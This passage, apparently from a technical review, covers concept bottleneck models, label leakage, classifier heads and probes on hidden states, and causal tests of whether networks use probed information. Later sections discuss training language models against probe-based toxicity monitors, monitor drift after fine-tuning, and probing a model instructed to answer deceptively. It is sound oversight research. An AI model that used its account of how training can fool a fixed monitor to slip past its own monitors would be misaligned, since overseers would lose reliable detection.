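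Selecting labels well also made correcting them more useful. The researchers deliberately undertrained their agents and then corrected a random half of the labels. Agents with the algorithm's labels earned the most reward, by margins of 87 per cent in MiniGrid and 40 per cent in CartPole but only 4 per cent in Pong and 0.5 per cent in Boxing.

### A bottleneck with no human labels

The system in Pravetz (2026), *Prism*, has a bottleneck with unnamed categories. Pravetz trained agents to play Go on a 7 × 7 board, froze the part of each network that encodes the board, and used K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the resulting hidden states into 64 groups. A new policy then learned to choose moves using only the current group's number.

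The bottleneck did not measurably hurt performance in Go. An agent trained with PPO won 99.1 per cent of its games with the bottleneck and 98.5 per cent without it. A weaker agent, trained with DQN, won 64.1 per cent with it and 54.5 per cent without it, but Pravetz attributes that apparent gain to random exploratory moves that only the version without the bottleneck made during the test.

The opponent, a program called GnuGo, was easy to exploit on such a small board. Another of Pravetz's agents put every position it met into the same group, so it could not react to the board, yet it still won 98 per cent of its games. The Go result is therefore weak evidence that a bottleneck does little harm to performance. In the video game Breakout, the same method cut the PPO agent's reward per life from 15.1 to 0.3, the level of random play. Pravetz attributes this to the fact that the groups did not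 reflect how the ball was moving, so states that required opposite actions were grouped together.

To check that the groups determine the agent's moves, Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced the group number in each with five others, one at a time. The move changed in 69.4 per cent of these 2,500 overrides. The group number is the policy's only input, so some effect was inevitable, and the figure mainly measures how often two groups lead to different moves.

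Another test replaced the agent's moves with random legal ones whenever a particular group was active. Doing this for group C16, active in 15.4 per cent of positions, cut the win rate from 100 to 51.8 per cent. Doing it for C47, the most common group, active in 33 per cent of positions, cut the rate only to 90.6 per cent. A random agent won only 3.5 per cent of games, although Pravetz describes 51.8 per cent as near a random agent's level. The test shows that good moves matter in C16 positions, but it doesn't show what those positions have in common.

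Prism has the opposite weakness to a side head. Its groups certainly influence the agent's behaviour, but nobody knows what they mean. A person who sees "C16" can't tell whether the label is right, so they can't correct it. Rerunning the clustering from a different random start also produces noticeably different groups, so a description of C16 would apply to only one trained system.

### How extra information leaks through a label

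Human labels can have a similar problem if the values passed to f carry more than the label's stated meaning. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose an agent needs to know whether a door is open and whether a key is on its left or right, but only the door has a label. g outputs the probability that the door is open, and joint training could arrive at these values:

| | Key on the left | Key on the right |
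|---|---|---|
| Door open | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Door closed | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The label is always correct when rounded to yes or no, but f can infer the key's position from the exact probability. If the four cases are equally common, the average cross-entropy is 0.025, compared with 0.010 if g always gave the right answer a probability of 0.99. Revealing the key's position therefore adds only 0.015β to the loss.

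Suppose the door is open and the key is on the right, but g mistakenly outputs 0.04. A supervisor corrects the label to 1. The nearest value f was trained on is 0.99, so the agent goes left, as if the key were there. The label is now correct, but the agent's behaviour is worse, as happened in the x-ray model with β = 0.01.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, measured leakage in the x-ray task by training models with only one of the ten labels. A model given only the true value of that label had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the label. The joint bottlenecks, which had to predict the label, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. A predicted label can be more informative than the true one only if it carries extra information. The best joint one-label model was almost as accurate as the joint model with all ten labels, which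 had an error of 0.42. Models trained independently or sequentially stayed much closer to the error expected from the true label.

Leakage can occur even when g never learns about the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained g to output the probabilities that a handwritten digit was a 4 and that it was a 5, using images that contained neither. The correct labels were always "no", so they contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network still learned to tell odd from even using the two probabilities, with 69 per cent accuracy compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This was possible because the probabilities depend on how closely an image resembles a 4 or a 5, which varies from digit to digit.

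In the other example, the task was to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had labels for only two of them. When those two labels disagree, the answer depends entirely on the third number. The true labels therefore allow an AUC of at most 0.875, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The joint bottleneck reached 0.999. Adding an unlabelled value to hold the missing information didn't keep extra information out of the labelled values.

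### Remedies and their price

The most direct remedy is to round each label to yes or no before f receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on two datasets whose labels were deliberately uninformative. Models given probabilities were highly accurate, which only leakage could explain, but their accuracy fell to about 50 per cent when the labels were rounded. Rounding limits each label to one bit but doesn't ensure that the bit means what it is supposed to. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no labels could together reveal a lot about an image.

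In independent training, f learns only from true labels, so it cannot learn to use extra information encoded in predicted labels. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that this may be the only version that provides the intended benefits of bottlenecks, but it was one of the two least accurate versions on the bird task. An agent in a simulator would train its policy on the true state and then switch to predicted labels, so the policy would first encounter prediction errors after training.

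Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Label sets are nearly always incomplete, and a model that can't pass on the missing information loses accuracy. On the bird data, the bottlenecks that limited leakage lost the most accuracy when labels were removed. The paper proposes allowing leakage but training the model to also perform well when a person has corrected every label. In the door-and-key example, f would then have to find the key even after the door's label had been set to exactly 1, so the information about the key would have to travel by a route that the correction leaves intact.

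Whether leakage, where the output also depends on information that no label names, is acceptable depends on what the labels are for. If a supervisor mainly wants to correct mistakes, leakage matters little as long as corrections reliably help. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a supervisor who inspects the predicted labels to understand the output, and leakage defeats that purpose. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete set of labels, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. However, such a model does act only on its labels.

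### What a bottleneck would require in BabyAI

If a bottleneck agent's policy f receives only rounded labels and has no memory of its own, the agent must choose its action with the same probabilities in any two situations that it labels the same way. Someone who knows f can therefore predict how the agent will respond to a given set of labels, and any correction to the labels reaches the policy. A side head guarantees neither property. The labels may be wrong in both designs.

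Van der Meer and colleagues would need many more labels than the name of the current target to give the Aware agent a bottleneck. In LICORICE, DoorKey needed twelve labels even on a 4 × 4 grid, covering the agent's position and direction, the positions of the key and the door, whether the door was open, and which neighbouring tiles were free. BEFORE (REPEAT) would also need a label for the number of visits left. Without it, the agent could not tell its first visit from its last unless the count leaked through another label.

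## Language models trained with classifiers on their hidden states

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Seven labels contain everything a Pong player needs, but no short list of labels would be enough to predict text. Researchers who want a language model to represent labels therefore usually keep its full hidden states and attach classifiers to them. They do this for two purposes, which affect the hidden states differently.

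Some researchers want to keep a fact readable from the model's hidden states. As in BabyAI, they add the classifier's cross-entropy to the loss, and this term is lowest when the classifier predicts the correct label. Others want to reduce a behaviour that the classifier detects, such as toxic language. They add a penalty βp, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to "toxic". This penalty doesn't use the correct label, so it is lowest when p is zero, even if the language is toxic.

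Suppose the model writes an insult and the classifier gives "toxic" a probability p of 0.7. If p rises to 0.9, the cross-entropy falls from 0.36 to 0.11, so training for readability pushes p up, while the penalty pushes it down. On harmless text, both push p down. Evidence that a classifier stays reliable under training for readability is therefore weak evidence that it stays reliable under the penalty.

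### Stories with known contents

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, started from a problem with written explanations of hidden states. Some tools train one network to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description, and they treat a good reconstruction as a sign that the description is faithful. Dingeto found that descriptions can pass this test with many false details. The proposed remedy, RECAP, trains the language model itself so that a probe can check chosen facts. Its loss has the familiar form:

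L = L_LM + β L_heads.

L_LM is the error in predicting the next token, and L_heads is the error of linear side heads attached to one layer. Dingeto used fresh probes for all measurements of decodability.

The first experiments used stories built from a template, so that the correct labels were known exactly. Each story mentions a character, a place and an object, and later an activity and an ending. Small models with eight layers and 256-dimensional hidden states were trained to predict these stories. The classifier heads take the fourth layer's hidden state at a point between the object and the activity. By then the model has processed three of the five facts, and of these it will need only the character's name again.

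When the model was trained with the heads at β = 0.3, fresh probes recovered all three facts perfectly in each of five runs, two of which used a different template. The prediction loss rose by only 0.001. As expected, the heads learned nothing about the activity and the ending, because the model had not yet seen them and the loss can't supply information missing from the input.

Making some facts easier to decode from the hidden states may make others harder to decode. When the heads covered only some of the three facts, decodability of the rest fell from 0.21–0.27 to 0.10–0.15. This result comes from a single run, and the effect did not recur in a larger model.

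Dingeto also tried a different loss, which pulled each hidden state towards its own reconstruction. At every strength tested, newly trained probes could no longer recover the facts, but the model predicted text as well as before. The information in a language model's hidden states can therefore change greatly without changing its prediction score.

### The price in a pretrained model

The main test used Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters, pretrained on ordinary text. Dingeto continued its training on 500 million tokens, with and without classifier heads, using the same text in the same order. The heads took the 768-dimensional hidden state at layer 6 as input. They were trained to predict whether each of K chosen words occurred in the last 64 tokens, and to identify the token eight positions back whenever it was one of those words.

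Prediction loss is the average cross-entropy on the next token, measured in nats. Perplexity is e raised to that loss, and it can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Increasing the loss by 0.010 nats raises perplexity by about 1 per cent, since e^0.010 is about 1.010.

The table compares each version with the control on new text. AUC here measures how reliably a fresh probe ranks cases with the word above cases without it. "Balanced" versions give more weight to the rare cases where a word is present.

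| Target words | β | Added loss (nats) | Added perplexity | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8, unbalanced | 1 | 0.047 | 4.8% | 1.00 |
| 64, unbalanced | 1 | 0.064 | 6.6% | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64, balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 1.0% | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512, balanced | 1 | 0.14–0.20 | 15–22% | 0.97–0.99 |

For 64 balanced words, the change in the language model's loss has a 95 per cent interval from −0.015 to +0.034 nats, based on three seeds per condition. This corresponds to between a 1.5 per cent decrease and a 3.5 per cent increase in perplexity. The experiment therefore rules out a large increase at this setting but doesn't show that there is none.

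Task performance falls far more in the 512-word version than in the 64-word version. The number of words is a plausible cause, as the theory of limited capacity would predict. β is also ten times larger, but the loss for word presence is averaged over the K words, so the weight per word rises only from 0.1/64 = 0.0016 to 1/512 = 0.0020. The larger β may still contribute, because it raises the weight on naming the earlier token tenfold.

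Dingeto also varied β from 1 down to 0.03 with 64 unbalanced words, running each setting once:

| β | Added loss (nats) | AUC for word presence | Accuracy in naming the earlier token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.79–0.81 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.79–0.81 | 99.7% |
| 0.03 | −0.003 | 0.79–0.81 | 95.3% |

In the control, a fresh probe identified the earlier token with only 11.5 per cent accuracy. The smallest weight raised this to 95.3 per cent with no measurable increase in loss, much as a small β did in the one-number example. But word presence was hardly more readable than in the control when β was below 1. The increase in loss was larger at β = 0.1 than at β = 0.3, which suggests that differences of 0.02 or 0.03 nats between single runs are noise.

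With 64 balanced words, nonlinear heads gave the same decodability as linear ones but increased the loss by 0.09 nats instead of 0.010. Moving the linear heads to layer 9 left the increase at about 0.01 nats.

### A head that always answered "absent"

With 512 unbalanced words, the classification heads' loss fell during training because they learned to predict "absent" every time. Newly trained probes recovered no more information from the hidden states than before.

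A classification head can greatly reduce its loss without using the hidden state. Suppose a word occurs in 1 per cent of the 64-token windows. A head that always gives "present" a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.69. If it always gives a probability of 0.01 instead, its cross-entropy is 0.056, which is 92 per cent lower.

Balancing multiplies the loss on "present" cases by the inverse of the word's frequency, capped at 100. In the example, a constant output of 0.01 now gives a loss of 4.6, and the best constant output, about 0.5, gives a loss of 1.4. The head can reduce the loss further only by distinguishing "present" cases from "absent" ones. With this change, the AUC for all 512 words rose to between 0.97 and 0.99.

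Balancing also explains why β = 0.1 was enough for 64 balanced words but not for unbalanced ones. For a word that occurs in one window in 50, the balanced loss gives each "present" case a weight of 0.1 × 50 = 5 before averaging, five times its weight in the unbalanced run with β = 1. Judged only by the heads' training loss, the failed run would have looked like a success.

### Decodability that needs upkeep

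Developers usually keep training a language model after its initial training, and the later stages may not include the classifier heads. To test whether the target words would stay readable from the hidden states, Dingeto trained the 64-word model and the control for another 2,000 steps on prediction alone, using a different kind of web text, and fitted new probes at each checkpoint. The table shows the probes' AUC for two groups of the target words.

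| Model | Further steps | Word presence (AUC) | Naming the earlier token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 0 | 0.98 and 0.99 | 99% |
| Heads removed | 250 | 0.83 and 0.85 | 32% |
| Heads removed | 1,000 | 0.81 and 0.82 | 18% |
| Heads removed | 2,000 | 0.79 and 0.81 | 17% |
| Heads used every tenth step | 2,000 | 0.85 and 0.90 | 89% |
| Control | 2,000 | 0.77 and 0.79 | 14% |

After 250 steps, the model had lost more than 70 per cent of its advantage over the control. New text of the original kind gave almost the same result at 2,000 steps, so the change of text did not cause the decline.

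Keeping the hidden states readable requires continued use of the heads, and using them throughout training raises the prediction loss by the same 0.010 nats as before. Dingeto concludes that using them on every tenth step retains most of the decodability. This is true of the earlier token, where 86 per cent of the advantage over the control survived, but the figures for word presence are only 37 and 55 per cent. Dingeto did not measure how this part-time use affects prediction. Restoring lost readability would be slow, since at β = 0.1 the heads could barely identify the earlier token after their first 400 steps of training.

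The words probably faded because predicting the next token does not require a linear record of them at layer 6. The Aware agent in BabyAI does need its current target to act, but it is unclear whether the target would stay readable after further training on reward alone.

Probes can also fail when the hidden states still contain the information. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two models without auxiliary heads, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models without refitting the probes. The probes detected harmful requests and personal information, among other things. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of cases. After quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, it fell that much in only 1 to 3 per cent. Probes for personal information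 were the most fragile.

Newly fitted probes recovered most of the accuracy that Duan's old probes had lost. The hidden state now encoded the facts along a different direction, and in a targeted test, a correction that needed no labels repaired every failing probe. In Dingeto's model, however, newly fitted probes also failed. An engineer who sees a monitor's accuracy drop would therefore want to refit it before concluding that the model no longer encodes the fact.

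Ordinary training can reduce how well information can be decoded from a model's hidden states, even when no classification head was ever attached and removed. *Represented but misread* (2026) probed language models for information about who wrote a passage, before and after post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text. Probe performance changed little at the positions of the passage. At the last position, where the model is about to answer, probes fitted separately to each version did less well after post-training in four of six model families, on at least one collection of texts.

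### Readable but barely used

The heads made only the chosen words easier to read from the hidden states. In all eight of Dingeto's runs with heads on Pythia-160M, other words were as easy to read as in the control. The depth-predicting maze agents had seemed to show a wider benefit, but it did not appear here, so a designer who uses RECAP has to know in advance which facts will matter.

The readable words also had almost no influence on what the model did. When Dingeto altered the hidden state at the point where the heads read it, behaviour changed by only about 0.003 (the paper gives no unit). This is one brief result, and the next section covers the several forms that tests of causal use take. The result may help explain why task performance fell so little. If later layers ignore the added record, it resembles the second number in the toy example, which did not reduce task performance.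 In that case, a supervisor could learn from a readout of these words what the text contained, but not why the model continued it as it did.

Information that a probe can read from hidden states does not always appear in a verbal description of them. Dingeto trained a second language model to describe the hidden states of Pythia-160M. Of the words it named as part of the context, 44 per cent had occurred there, compared with 6 per cent for the control. A probe that found the same share of the context words was right about 80 per cent of the time. Larger describing models and direct rewards for true statements did not close this gap.

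These results all come from one author and small models, mostly with a single seed per setting. The only measure of capability is text-prediction loss, so it is unknown whether a 1 per cent rise in perplexity would affect harder skills such as reasoning. The labels were also unusually simple, because a program can check whether a word has occurred. A label such as "the user is joking" would introduce labelling errors.

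### Thirty-three thousand concepts at a larger scale

Much larger models with built-in labels exist, but they provide less evidence about how much a side head reduces task performance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. An automatic pipeline labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts, and the training loss included the cross-entropy of predicting them. Just before the output, the model splits its hidden state into a part built from these named concepts, a part built from unnamed concepts it learned by itself, and a remainder. Every output score is the exact sum of the three contributions, so information can also reach the output without passing through the bottleneck of named concepts.

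To measure how much the concepts reduce performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without them at several compute budgets. They report that the concepts shift the scaling trend by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with model size. The evidence is indirect. In the fitted trends for ordinary language models, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 13 per cent without concepts and 15 per cent with them. If those trends continued, concepts would eventually make a model better. A likelier explanation, which the team points out, is that the concept module takes up so much of the smallest models that the later improvement looks steeper. The module makes up 89 per cent of the parameters at the smallest size and 4 per cent at 8 billion.

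No one trained an 8-billion-parameter version without concepts, so their effect on performance at that size is unknown. Steerling's loss was within 0.11 nats of the value predicted from the small models, but the accuracy of that prediction doesn't show how much the concepts affected the loss. On standard benchmarks, Steerling came within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The shortfall could come from the concepts, the smaller amount of compute or Steerling's unusual way of generating text.

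The interpretability measures improved with scale, although none of them is the accuracy of a fresh probe. In Steerling, concepts account for 88 per cent of the size of the output scores. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, so it doesn't show how much of an output a person could understand. The error in predicting named concepts was 0.002, but Dingeto's failed head is a reason for caution. Giving every concept the same tiny probability would produce an average cross-entropy of about 0.0015 if a passage expressed five of 33,000 equally common concepts. Another test is more reassuring. A language model rated how well the words each concept promotes match its name, and the average was 3.8 out of 5, although the training had not aimed at this directly.

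### Training against a toxicity detector

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used classifiers for the second purpose. Training a model against a fixed detector can lower the detector's score without removing the behaviour, so they wanted to know how reliable probes would remain after such training and whether the training would reduce toxic language at all.

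The model was Gemma-3-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, in a version without safety training. It responded to toxic comments from an online discussion dataset. A separate text classifier judged the responses and labelled 22 or 23 per cent of them toxic before the model was trained. The probes were linear classifiers on the average hidden state at layer 20, each fitted to 500 responses.

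One of the two methods compared was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to predict toxic comments with the probe's penalty βp added to the loss. This imitates a developer who wants to train a model on unfiltered text without making it more toxic. The probe stayed fixed, and its gradient flowed into the hidden states.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The original model generated five responses to each prompt, and the probe ranked them by toxicity. The response it ranked least toxic became the preferred one, and the response it ranked most toxic became the rejected one. No gradient passed from the probe into the model. A comparison run used the text classifier to rank the responses instead.

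The table gives the share of toxic responses and the AUC of three kinds of probe: the original probes used in training, held-out probes fitted before training but not used in it, and probes retrained afterwards. Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a check on general ability.

| Training | Toxic | Original | Held-out | Retrained | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 34.2 |
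| Fine-tuning, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 | 33.9 |
| Fine-tuning, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 | 34.0 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | n/a | 0.866 | 0.770 | 37.2 |
| DPO, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 | 37.0 |
| DPO, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 36.9 |

The penalty barely reduced toxicity in fine-tuning. Each toxicity rate comes from 100 prompts, so the drop from 38 to 35 per cent is only three responses. In a separate sweep with ten probes, raising β from 1 to 1,000 did not steadily reduce toxicity under any of three ways of combining the probes. DPO reduced toxicity much more, however the responses were ranked. Using probes did not worsen perplexity with either method, though perplexity is a narrow test of ability.

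After fine-tuning with one probe, that probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. A retrained probe reached 0.973, so toxicity was still as readable as before, along a slightly different direction. AUC depends only on how a probe ranks responses, so a monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed score could have worsened more than the drop in AUC indicates. Wehner and Fritz expect that resetting the threshold would restore much of the monitor's accuracy.

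With DPO, toxicity surprisingly stayed easier to read when probes ranked the responses than when the text classifier did. Retrained probes scored 0.926 or 0.992 after probe ranking and 0.770 after classifier ranking. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model must keep the features the probe used for ranking, because they separate preferred from rejected responses. In fine-tuning, by contrast, the gradient acts on those features directly and can change them.

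This explanation is incomplete because, in both versions of DPO, the model learns only from pairs of texts and never receives a probe's score. The probe may pick pairs that differ in a way the model already represents clearly, and training on such pairs might reinforce that distinction, but nobody has tested this.

The difference could well be due to chance, because every result comes from one seed. If the AUC values rest on the same 100 prompts, the classifier-ranked model produced only 11 toxic responses, and a standard formula gives 0.770 a margin of error of about 0.17 either way, which is just wide enough to include 0.926. Wehner and Fritz warn that the results are noisy and that they can't tell whether DPO removed the tendency or left a trace of it that can still be detected when the text is harmless.

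### Using probes as a reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire applied a similar idea to a larger model and a behaviour that is harder to check. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct or withdraw its own false claims. A stronger model, which could search the web, labelled examples, and the team trained probes to predict those labels from hidden states. The probes supplied part of the reward for reinforcement learning. They took their input from a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, so no gradient passed from them into the hidden states of the model being trained.

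The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Most of that reduction came from monitoring the model as it wrote and inserting corrections into the text, while the trained model alone accounted for only 10 percentage points. Answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before, so the reduction did not come from saying less.

General ability changed little. Across ten standard benchmarks, the largest change was a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and several scores rose slightly. The reward probes selected good corrections equally often when applied to the original model and the trained one. Prasad and colleagues made that comparison with a single seed and did not fit new probes, so it shows that the old probes still worked, but not whether the facts had become easier or harder to decode.

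In this experiment and in DPO, the probes influenced training only by evaluating text, and they remained useful afterwards. The original probe lost some accuracy only in the design where a penalty's gradient passed through it into the hidden state. Whether the gradient passes through the probe may therefore matter more than whether a probe is used, but the studies differ in model, behaviour and amount of training. Prasad and colleagues caution that longer optimisation could change their result. It is still disputed whether developers should train on internal signals at all.

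## Whether the network uses what the classifier can read

A newly trained probe measures what an observer can read from a hidden state, which may differ from what the network acts on. In a concept bottleneck, a researcher can test whether the network uses a label by overwriting it and checking whether the agent's behavior changes. This doesn't work with a side head, because the policy never receives its output, so the researcher has to alter the hidden state or the input instead.

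### Nudging a language model towards the right verb

Giulianelli and colleagues altered the hidden states of a two-layer LSTM language model. They tested whether the model made present-tense verbs agree with their subjects, as in "suggests" rather than "suggest" after "an official estimate issued in 2003". Diagnostic classifiers could read from the model's activations whether the subject was singular or plural. When the model favoured the wrong verb form, the classifiers were already less accurate at the subject, before any distracting noun had appeared.

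The researchers therefore paused the model just after the subject. They computed the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the activations, moved the activations slightly in the direction that lowered the error, and ran the model on the rest of the sentence without changing its parameters. The correct verb was then more probable in 85.4 per cent of ordinary sentences, up from 78.1, and in 75.6 per cent of nonsense sentences with the same grammar, up from 70.7. The test has only 41 ordinary sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so these are net gains of 3 and 18 sentences.

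If the choice of verb did not depend on anything the classifier reads, the nudge should not have affected it. Classifiers applied later in the sentence also recovered the number more accurately, so the change lasted. But because the researchers supplied the correct number themselves, their result shows that the record of number can influence the verb, which is slightly weaker than showing that the model relies on it in an undisturbed run. They also report no control in which they moved the activations equally far in a random direction.

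### Removing what a classifier can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did the opposite and deleted the readable information. If a classifier reads a property along the direction w, the deletion is

h ← h − ((w · h)/‖w‖²) w.

In the worked gradient step, the hidden state is (0.2, 0.4) and the classifier compares the two entries, so w = (1, −1). Deleting the component along w changes the state to (0.3, 0.3), which makes the classifier's two scores equal, as they would be for any other input. A policy that uses only the sum of the entries makes the same choice as before, because the sum is still 0.6, but a policy that uses their difference loses that information, because the difference is now zero for every input.

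Other directions may encode the same property, so Elazar and colleagues fitted a new classifier to what remained and repeated the deletion until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides, and measured how often it still predicted the correct word. Before any deletion, it was correct 94 per cent of the time. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

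| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted (of 768) | Word accuracy, random deletion | Word accuracy, targeted deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11% | 76% | 738 | 12% | 7% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 13% | 90% | 585 | 56% | 12% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 32% | 92% | 264 | 90% | 62% |
| Type of named entity | 86% | 94% | 133 | 93% | 83% |
| Start of a phrase | 59% | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
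| End of a phrase | 59% | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest evidence that the network uses what the classifier can read. Deleting 264 random directions lowered accuracy by about 4 points, while deleting the directions that encoded part of speech lowered it by 32. Restoring the true labels and retraining the output layer brought accuracy back to 97 per cent, so the missing labels were enough to explain the drop. The classifier could also read phrase boundaries easily, but deleting them did not lower accuracy.

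The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is weak, because deleting 738 of 768 directions at random lowered accuracy nearly as much as the targeted deletion. In a second experiment, where the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, both deletions left accuracy at 4.7 per cent. Phrase boundaries mattered slightly in that setting. Deleting them lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for random directions. Whether a network uses a property can therefore depend on the task it is doing.

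### Why unused facts remain readable

A hidden state is computed from the input, so it may retain any property of the input, whether or not the task needs that property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences from one network's hidden states with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for the same network trained on mixed tenses.

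Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the two figures fell to about 63 per cent, still above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In an artificial task, they inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings a network had to compare. The letter was irrelevant to the comparison, but a probe could detect it from the hidden states. With smaller hidden states, the probe detected the letter less accurately and the network did the task just as well, as one would expect if the network stores irrelevant information in spare capacity.

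Because the input already determines much of what a probe can read, *Before the Choice* (2026) argues that researchers should compare any probe with a baseline that reconstructs the fact from the input, and should test separately whether the network uses the fact. A probe may also rely on something that merely correlates with the fact, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

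Decodability can stay constant while behaviour changes. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed two language models through 143,000 training steps. One model's predictions came closest to plain word frequencies at step 128 and the other's at step 256, and both then moved away. Probes could still decode each word's frequency from the hidden states long afterwards.

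### Used and unused parts of one probe

A probe can combine information that affects behaviour with information that does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for whether a statement is true, in a 9-billion-parameter model instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They broke each hidden state into components with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates the state as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the components by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's answer. Only 12 components appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

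Deleting 16 components that ranked highly on both lists changed the answer for 13 per cent of statements. Deleting 16 that only the probe weighted heavily changed it for 6 per cent, and deleting 16 random ones changed it for 1 per cent. When the researchers chose the components on half the data and tested them on the other half, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2 and 8.5 per cent. The components that moved the probe's reading most had the smaller effect on the answer.

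### A supervised latent that the model can do without

None of these networks had an auxiliary loss. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, studied a model that did, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which answers questions about images. Before it writes an answer, the model produces a series of vectors called latents and takes each one back in as its next input. Training pulls each latent h_t towards v_t, the model's encoding of the image region that matters for the question:

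L = L_answer + β MSE(h_t, v_t).

L_answer is the cross-entropy on the answer text, MSE is the mean squared error, and β is 0.1. Researchers who use such latents often judge them by their cosine similarity to v_t, assuming that a closer match will give better answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption with five versions of the training. The noise version adds random noise to the model's input encodings. The early-release version drops the auxiliary loss after 1,500 of the 2,500 steps. The two-stage version makes the model match a wider region before the relevant one, and the three-stage version inserts unsupervised latents between them.

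They trained linear probes to predict the letter of the correct answer at two positions, the last latent and the later hidden state from which the model produces its answer. In the corruption test, they set the latents to zero, added noise of three strengths, or substituted latents from another question. The table shows accuracy on V*Bench, a set of 191 questions about small details in images.

| Version | Cosine similarity | Accuracy | Probe at the latent | Probe at the answer | Effect of corruption (points) |
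|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.555 | 70.2% | 32.5% | 69.1% | −2.6 to +1.6 |
| Noise | 0.556 | 71.7% | 41.9% | 66.0% | −2.6 to −0.5 |
| Early release | 0.464 | 69.6% | 33.0% | 64.9% | −1.1 to +2.1 |
| Two-stage | 0.777 | 57.1% | 35.6% | 50.2% | −0.5 to +2.1 |
| Three-stage | 0.769 | 57.1% | 34.6% | 48.7% | +2.1 to +4.2 |

The versions with the best-matched latents were the least accurate, and the correlation between cosine similarity and accuracy across all five versions was −0.94. Corrupting the latents never changed accuracy by more than about four percentage points, or eight questions, and it raised the three-stage version's accuracy every time. Always guessing "A" would be right 37 per cent of the time, and the probe at the latent was more accurate than that only in the noise version.

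Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model largely bypasses the latents. In their account, the auxiliary loss affects accuracy because its gradient changes parameters that the model also uses to produce answers. The latents would then matter little at test time.

The correlation only weakly supports any general claim. It depends on the two staged versions. Among the other three it is +0.73, which is also weak evidence because it rests on only three points. The researchers checked that no single version drives the correlation between the answer-position probe and accuracy, but they report no such check for cosine similarity. The staged versions also produced more latents (16 per stage, against 8 in total), which may have hurt accuracy regardless of how well the latents matched. The researchers trained each version only once.

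The shared-parameter explanation has better support. The baseline beat the three-stage version by 14.2 points with the latents intact and by 9.5 points with every latent set to zero, so most of the difference must come from elsewhere in the model. But every version was trained with the auxiliary loss for at least part of training, so the study can't show whether that loss raised or lowered accuracy overall.

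"Bypassed" may also be too strong. The model still had access to the whole image during the corruption test, so it may have taken from the image what the latents normally supply. Zhang and colleagues also report changes in accuracy, not how many answers changed. Accuracy would stay the same if corruption made ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. The low probe score at the latent is also unsurprising, because a latent can encode that a car is red without encoding that "red" is option C.

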